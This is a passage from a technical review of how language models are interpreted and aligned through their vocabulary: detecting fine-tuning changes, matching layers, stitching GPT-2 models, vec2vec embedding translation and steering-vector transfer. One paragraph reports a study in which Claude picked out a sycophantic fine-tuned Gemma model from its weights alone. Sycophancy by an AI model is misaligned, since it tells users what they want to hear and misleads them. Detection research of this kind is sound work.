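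They also used the directions to look for unknown changes by having GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the OLMo and Llama models. When they gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The film-review lists lack this kind of check. However, the method loses the main advantage of Dar and colleagues' approach, which is that it needs no text, and can find only behaviour that occurs in the text it is given.

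Looking for the weights that changed helps little after broad training. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions and reports that only 2 of 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B, stayed identical. When developers fine-tune only some of the matrices, a trained detector can help find them. The one in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) beat the next-best method by five percentage points on a score that balances precision and recall. Neither approach uses the vocabulary, and locating the changes does not show what they mean.

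A language model can also interpret the weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, one honest and one sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Using the weights, embedding matrix and vocabulary, Claude identified the sycophantic version in all six attempts without running either model. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64. In an earlier study by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts when given only the weights.

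Kundu fixed the grading rules in advance. Elsewhere in the study, Claude correctly identified all ten control networks as untrained. But when asked what language three small text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model had learned Python and another romanised Japanese. An automated reader can evidently fall back on a likely answer, much as a person who knows that a model was trained on film reviews may find film words in its lists.

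The closest successors to the film-review experiment read words from the model's activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in hidden states at each of the first five tokens and translated each average into vocabulary items. They did this with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt and records the word the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better. Across 33 fine-tuned models, 20% to 80% of its top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

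Minder and colleagues also tested whether the words were useful by giving them to an AI agent, along with text generated by adding the difference to the model's activity. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

These traces came mostly from narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer identified the purpose reliably. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. They suspect that a model overfits to whatever its training examples all share. The examples in a set of only film reviews share a lot, so Dar and colleagues probably tested their method on an easy case.

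*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) did better on diluted data by comparing only the models' outputs. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method subtracts the old model's score for every vocabulary item from the new model's, records the items that rose most, and counts how often each recurs. It found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. An agent that received the words also did better than one that didn't. For a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, Kocher and colleagues grouped words whose scores rose in the same places. One group contained "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", and another was almost entirely capitalised word pieces, which they traced to the headings in the training documents.

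## Matching layers and joining models through a shared vocabulary

Two language models that started training from different random weights compute in different feature spaces. The 300th coordinate of a hidden state in one model has no relation to the 300th coordinate in the other, so comparing their weights number by number is pointless. If the models share a tokenizer, however, projection gives every weight vector one score per vocabulary item, and item 300 is the same in both models. Dar and colleagues therefore treat embedding space as a universal space that depends only on the tokenizer. They tested this idea in two experiments, one matching the layers of two BERT models and the other feeding the hidden states of one GPT-2 model into the layers of another.

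### Matching the layers of two BERT models

MultiBERTs is a set of 25 BERT models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Dar and colleagues took two of them, A and B, each with 12 layers, and multiplied every weight vector by its own model's embedding matrix. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each projected vector from A and each projected vector from B. They took absolute values, since two models might store the same information with opposite signs, and averaged them for each pair of layers, one from each model. This gave a 12-by-12 table S, where S_ij is the similarity of layer i in A to layer j in B.

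The last step uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of layers with the highest total similarity. Dar and colleagues did this separately for each kind of weight.

For every kind of weight, layers tended to pair with the same-numbered layer in the other model. In a random pairing, only one layer in 12 would match on average. When Dar and colleagues skipped the projection and correlated the raw weights, the pairing looked random. They concluded that corresponding layers of separately trained models "serve a similar function".

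BERT's non-linear output layer violates the theory's condition. The matching may have worked anyway because the condition matters little, as Dar and colleagues believe, or for a reason largely unrelated to the theory.

### A simpler explanation for the match

S averages over all pairs of vectors, not only the best-matching ones. A layer of BERT-base has 3,072 feed-forward keys, so each entry of S for keys is an average of about 9.4 million correlations. Even if every key in a layer of A correlated perfectly with one key in the same layer of B, those pairs would add only about 0.0003 to the average. S must therefore measure something that many vectors in a layer have in common.

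It could be a single pattern that runs through most projected vectors, such as a contrast between frequent and rare words. Suppose the vectors in layer i carry this pattern with average strength a_i in both models and are otherwise unrelated. Then

S_ij = a_i · a_j.

Pairing the two models' layers in order of strength always gives the highest total, which means pairing each layer with the same-numbered layer in the other model. With three layers of strength 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the same-number pairing gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14, and the reversed pairing gives 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.10. The algorithm would then find a perfect match between layers that share nothing except the strength of one pattern. This only requires the two models to have similar strengths at similar depths, which seems likely if they have the same design and training data.

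This explanation is untested, and the comparison with raw weights doesn't rule it out, because a shared pattern over words would also line up between models only after projection. One test would be to remove the component common to all projected vectors and run the matching again. If layers with the same number still matched, they would share something more specific. The table S would also help, because under the simple explanation every row has its highest value in the same column, the one for the strongest layer. If each layer had its own counterpart, each row would peak on the diagonal.

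Even a specific match would show only that two layers have similar word scores. To show that they do the same job, one would have to put a layer from one model into the other and see whether it still worked. This requires a map between the two feature spaces.

### Building the map

Dar and colleagues' second experiment uses such a map. Let v be a hidden state of model A, written as a row. Its vocabulary scores are vE_A, where E_A is A's embedding matrix. We want the hidden state w of model B whose own scores, wE_B, are as close as possible to these, so we minimise

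‖wE_B − vE_A‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution w = vE_A E_B⁺, where E_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E_B. The whole translation is therefore multiplication by one fixed matrix,

K = E_A E_B⁺.

K needs no training and no text.

The map is exact when E_A = R E_B for some matrix R, because E_B E_B⁺ is the identity and so K equals R. For example, let B be the earlier toy model, with cat at (1, 0), dog at (0.8, 0.6) and tax at (0, 1), and let A be the same model rotated by 90 degrees, with cat at (0, 1), dog at (−0.6, 0.8) and tax at (−1, 0). The hidden state (0, 1) in A scores 1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0 for tax. Multiplying it by K = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] gives (1, 0), which has the same scores in B.

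Real models don't meet this condition. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 coordinates and GPT-2 base has 768, so going from medium to base loses at least 256 dimensions. The fit also weights every vocabulary item equally, including thousands of rare word pieces that matter little for most texts.

### Three good runs out of eleven

Dar and colleagues ran film reviews through the pretrained GPT-2 medium up to some layer, multiplied the hidden states by K, and passed them to the three layers of GPT-2 base that they had fine-tuned to classify reviews. Joining parts of two networks this way is called stitching. They tried stitching at different layers of GPT-2 medium and repeated the experiment with 11 random seeds.

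Three of the 11 runs reached roughly 70% accuracy on IMDB when the stitch was at one of the top layers. The other eight were not clearly better than chance, which is 50%. In the walkthrough, Dar admits that stitching "does not work as smoothly as expected" and hopes that further research will fix it. The paper's introduction gives the success rate as 30%, but 3 of 11 is 27%, and with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 61%.

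The pretrained models and K are the same in every run, so the differences between runs presumably come from randomness in the fine-tuning. Apparently, only some fine-tuned layers still work when the translation is imprecise.

Dar and colleagues don't report a control that uses a meaningless map, so the 70% is hard to interpret. GPT-2 medium's hidden states probably already separate positive from negative reviews to some extent, and almost any linear map would pass on some of that information. The fine-tuned layers might then respond to it in the right direction by luck. A good control would shuffle which word belongs to which vector in one of the embedding matrices and recompute K.

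A meaningless map, however, should give reversed results about as often as correct ones, and a run with 30% accuracy would be as striking as one with 70%. The accuracy axis in Dar and colleagues' plot starts at about 45%, so no run seems to have been strongly reversed. If each of the three strong results could have gone either way, all three would be correct one time in eight, so the three correct results are weak evidence that K carries some real information.

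K translates hidden states and leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, in the feature space of GPT-2 base, although the abstract describes the experiment as "translating" the parameters of a fine-tuned classifier into those of another model. Translating the weights would mean rewriting the three layers to work inside GPT-2 medium. This would be harder because it would require one map for what the layers read from the hidden state and another for what they write to it.

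### Aligning models without a shared vocabulary

Two years later, Dar returned to the problem with a different kind of model in *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025). The paper calls the earlier stitching equivalent to relative representations, a method that Moschella and colleagues published in 2022. This method describes a data point by its similarity to a fixed set of reference points, called anchors. Two models that represent the same things as similar will give the point roughly the same description. The vocabulary scores hE fit this pattern, with every word vector as an anchor and the inner product as the measure of similarity.

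*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that relative representations combine one model's encoder with a decoder that takes the similarities as input. The stitching needs no training, but someone has to build and train the decoder for this format. Dar and colleagues instead translate the scores back into B's feature space, so they can use ordinary layers.

Both methods need to know which anchor in one model corresponds to which in the other, and a shared tokenizer provides this automatically. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether text-embedding models could be matched without known correspondences. These models turn a whole passage into a single vector, mostly for use in search. Their method, vec2vec, receives vectors from two models for two different sets of texts, with no pairs. It trains networks to translate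 between the models so that a second network can't distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and so that translating a vector into the other model's space and back returns the original. The work was motivated by security, because an attacker with a stolen database of vectors could translate them into the space of a known model and recover information about the texts.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors was the one for the same text. They used five models, which gives 20 directions of translation. In the six directions among gte, stella and e5, the test is uninformative because leaving the vectors unchanged gives 99% to 100% accuracy. In the other 14, unchanged vectors do no better than chance, while vec2vec finds the right text 82% to 100% of the time. Translation is less accurate when the texts differ from those used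 in training. On patient records, accuracy was 60% instead of 99% when translating from granite to gtr, and 1% instead of 84% from gtr to e5.

Dar suspected that a rotation would be enough and that the adversarial training was unnecessary. mini-vec2vec centres the vectors, sorts each set into 20 clusters, and computes how similar the clusters in each set are to one another. It then looks for the pairing π of clusters that makes the two similarity tables agree best, by maximising

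Σᵢⱼ S^A_ij · S^B_π(i)π(j).

The matched cluster centres serve as anchors. Dar repeats the clustering 30 times to average out bad matches. Dar then uses the anchors to find the 50 nearest neighbours from B for each vector from A, pairs the vector with their average, and computes the rotation that best fits these artificial pairs. Further rounds of pairing and fitting improve the map.

On the same five models, Dar got 96% to 100% accuracy in all 20 directions. The largest gains over vec2vec were between gtr and e5, where accuracy rose from 84% to 98% in one direction and from 82% to 96% in the other. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and uses 60,000 texts, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU and uses two million. The method occasionally finds a poorer solution for gtr and gte, with about 90% accuracy. Dar compared the methods on general questions and answers,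 not patient records, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simpler map works better on unfamiliar text.

These results support the assumption behind K that separately trained models arrange meanings in a similar way, up to roughly a rotation, but they don't show that stitching should work well. After the final step, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71. Dar notes that this understates the similarity of the original vectors, because centring removes a large part that they all share. Even so, a translation can be accurate enough to pick one text out of 8,192 but too inaccurate for a later layer to process. Text embeddings are also a model's final output, whereas stitching uses hidden states from intermediate layers.

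### Moving steering vectors and features

Transferring a single direction is a less demanding use of a shared vocabulary. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states to make some behaviour more or less likely. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used a linear map between word vectors to move a steering matrix from GPT-2 large to models with 124 million to 6 billion weights.

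Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, first checked how far the token vectors of related models agree. They took the same 20,000 tokens in each model, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were mostly high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though in the Llama models with separate input and output vectors, only the output vectors agreed well. The correlations were low in Gemma 2, even though its models share a tokenizer. Two models with a common vocabulary therefore have the same coordinates, but they may arrange the tokens differently.

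Lee and colleagues then fitted a linear map from one model's output word vectors to another's and applied it to steering vectors, a method they call EMB2EMB. For behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, vectors transferred from Llama 3 1B and 3B mostly had effects on the 8B model similar to those of its own vectors. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from GPT-2, vectors from other sizes of GPT-2 usually reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own. The transferred vectors were sometimes readable. The words closest to one for short-sighted choices, moved from the 8B model to the 3B model, included "simpler" and "immediate". *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) later used EMB2EMB to move a probe vector from a model trained on one task to a general reasoning model.

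EMB2EMB resembles K but solves a different least-squares problem. K preserves a vector's scores, while EMB2EMB maps each of A's word vectors to its counterpart in B. The two agree if the models differ by a rotation, but not if they differ in scale. If A's word vectors are twice as long as B's, K doubles a hidden state and EMB2EMB halves it. This hardly matters for steering, because researchers adjust the strength by hand. It may matter more for stitching, especially if the difference in scale varies by direction.

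A trained map suggests how well K could have worked. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran pairs of related models on the same text and trained a linear map with a constant offset to predict one model's hidden states from the other's. They measured the loss on next-token prediction, where lower is better. GPT-2 small, another name for GPT-2 base, has a loss of 3.07 on its own. When its later layers received translated hidden states from GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.35, or 9% higher. The 2023 experiment joined the same two models in the same direction. A linear map can evidently connect them fairly well, so the unreliable results in 2023 probably came from the fine-tuned layers or from deriving the map from word vectors, although the two experiments used different layers and tasks.

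In the opposite direction, the stitched model had a loss of 3.08, compared with 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. It was no better than GPT-2 small, so the larger model's later layers couldn't make up for what the smaller model's early layers had missed. Stitching Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave the worst result, a loss 39% higher than the 9B model's own. This fits the low agreement that Lee and colleagues found in that family.

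Chen and colleagues also used the maps to move sparse autoencoders from a small model to a larger one. Starting from a transferred autoencoder cut the computation needed to train one for the larger model by 30% to 50%, though the transferred autoencoders were not good enough to use directly.

| Work | What it moves | Source of the map | Training | Shared tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues | Hidden states | Both embedding matrices | None | Required |
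| Lee and colleagues | Steering vectors | Word vectors of shared tokens | None beyond a least-squares fit | Required |
| Chen and colleagues | Hidden states, features | Hidden states for the same text | A linear map with an offset | Used in all tests |
| Jha and colleagues | Text embeddings | Embeddings of different texts | Several neural networks | Not required |
| Dar, mini-vec2vec | Text embeddings | Embeddings of different texts | None beyond repeated fitting | Not required |

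### Moving fine-tuning itself

Work from 2026 comes closer to translating parameters, as the 2023 abstract promised. The aim is to take the change that fine-tuning made to one model and add an equivalent change to another, without training the second model. If hidden states translate as h_B = h_A K and K has an inverse, a change Δ to a weight matrix that maps one hidden state to another should become

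K⁻¹ Δ K.

The first factor translates B's hidden state into A's space, and the last translates the result back. When the models have different widths, K has no inverse, and many changes to B could count as equivalent.

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) deals with this by looking for a change that has the same effect on the activity of B's layers as the original had on A's. Its method, Theseus, uses rotations to align the two models' internal representations, and it outperformed existing methods on both vision and language models. It finds the rotations from the models' activity, so unlike K it needs example inputs, but it doesn't need a vocabulary and can be used on vision models that have none. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) addresses the same problem for models that share an architecture but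 may differ in width.
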